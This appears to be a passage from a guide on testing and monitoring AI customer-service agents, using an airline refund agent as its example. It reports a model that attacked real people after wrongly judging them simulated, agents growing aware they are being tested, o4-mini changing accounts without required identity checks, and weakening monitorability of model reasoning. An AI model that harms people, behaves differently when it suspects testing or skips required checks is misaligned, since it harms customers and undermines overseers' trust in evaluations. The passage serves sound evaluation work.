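A test failure still counts even if the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An agent that can mistake real people for part of a test might do the same with real customers. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

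The obvious remedy is to make scenarios realistic, with full-sized databases, ordinary names and messages copied from real calls. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to check whether this has worked. The evaluators collect records of real deployments and of test runs, show a model one of each, and ask which is more likely to be the test. They do this with a standard test harness and an improved one. An airline could do the same with 100 pairs. If the model is right about half the time, it can't tell the records apart, at least when asked. If it is right 80 times, its explanations will show which details to change.

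There is less evidence that realism makes test results match behaviour in use. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts in which the model never mentioned an evaluation. It cautions that this is far from enough to rule out the model recognising the test in subtler ways, and that a simulated deployment is never a perfect copy of a real one. Comparing test results with real ones, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what the agent says or notices. Once the airline's agent is taking calls, staff can grade how it handles a sample of real refund requests, using the same rules as for the refund scenarios. A large difference in results on similar requests would mean that the scenarios are a poor guide, whatever the reason.

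Testers should start every scenario in a new session, because an agent can become more aware that it is being tested as a conversation goes on. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports this effect in AI characters that were each given a series of test questions in one long conversation. One character remarked that it was going through a "lightning round" of scenarios.

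### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the agent that produced it. When something changes, the team has to decide which results still hold:

| What changed | What to rerun | What the team can keep |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Every scenario, with repeated runs of the dangerous ones | The scenarios, and tests of ordinary code |
| The instructions | Every scenario, with repeated runs of the dangerous ones | The scenarios, and tests of ordinary code |
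| One tool | Every scenario that might use it, and one run of each of the others | Tests of the other tools' code |
| The grader | Only the grading, on stored logs | The logs |
| The callers | Scenarios for any new kind of request | Results for each existing kind, with new weights |

Replacing an agent's model can introduce new faults while barely changing the pass rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each succeeded on between 37% and 42% of the τ²-bench runs that Sharma and colleagues examined. Sonnet wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message 449 times, a fault o4-mini never showed. But o4-mini was the only one of the three that changed customers' accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times.

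The effects of changing the instructions are just as hard to predict, because the model reads all of them on every call. A new paragraph about baggage could affect how the agent handles refunds. Changing a tool's description can also affect scenarios that don't use that tool, so those scenarios need at least one run too. A team that can't repeat every scenario can run the whole suite once and save the repeated runs for scenarios in which a mistake would do serious harm.

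Keeping old scores is reasonable when a change can't have affected them. In February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its harness, environments and limits for SWE-bench Verified. It reran the key models, whose scores rose significantly, and removed the older results from its main chart. When it later tidied the code that supplies tools to certain OpenAI models, it kept the existing scores because it didn't expect the change to affect them. To be more certain, a team could rerun a few dozen scenarios after any change it believes is harmless.

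If only the callers change, the agent's results for each kind of request still hold, but the weights need updating. The airline's weighted failure rate was 2.1% when refunds made up 5% of calls and look-ups 70%. If refunds rise to 25% and look-ups fall to 50% after a week of storms, the same test results give a failure rate of 5.1%. This figure assumes that the new refund requests resemble the old ones, but an agent may handle some refund requests better than others. If many callers now want refunds because of a storm, the suite needs refund scenarios that involve storms.

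A model's training can also become inadequate when people start using the model differently. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough when people mainly chatted with the models, but it did not carry over well to agents that take actions.

### Combining a suite with staged release and monitoring

A passing suite is still useful for ruling out known faults. If last spring's version of the agent refunded an insistent stranger on 30% of runs, nine clean runs of the same scenario are good evidence that the fault is gone, provided the grader would detect it. That conclusion doesn't depend on how often such callers appear.

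The airline can release the agent in stages to check what the suite can't. It might start with 1% of calls and a low limit on refunds, and increase the share only if the results are good. These calls come from real customers, so nobody has to invent them or worry that they look artificial. If staff read 300 of them chosen at random and find no failures, the 1% bound on the failure rate applies to actual use, at least for that period and those callers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar approach for the company's own models, which combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployments and adversarial audits.

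If the grader in the earlier example monitored 100,000 calls a month, it would raise 2,780 flags, 1,980 of them false. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who receive too many alerts will stop acting on them, and suggest ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates. Monitors that depend on a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For refunds, the airline can avoid relying on the agent's reasoning by using ordinary code to compare every payment with the record of identity checks.

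A staged release is also a poor way to find rare faults. If the agent wrongly refunds a stranger on one call in 5,000, the first 1,000 calls have only an 18% chance of including such a refund. Test scenarios in which a stranger asks for a refund can expose the fault before it costs the airline money.
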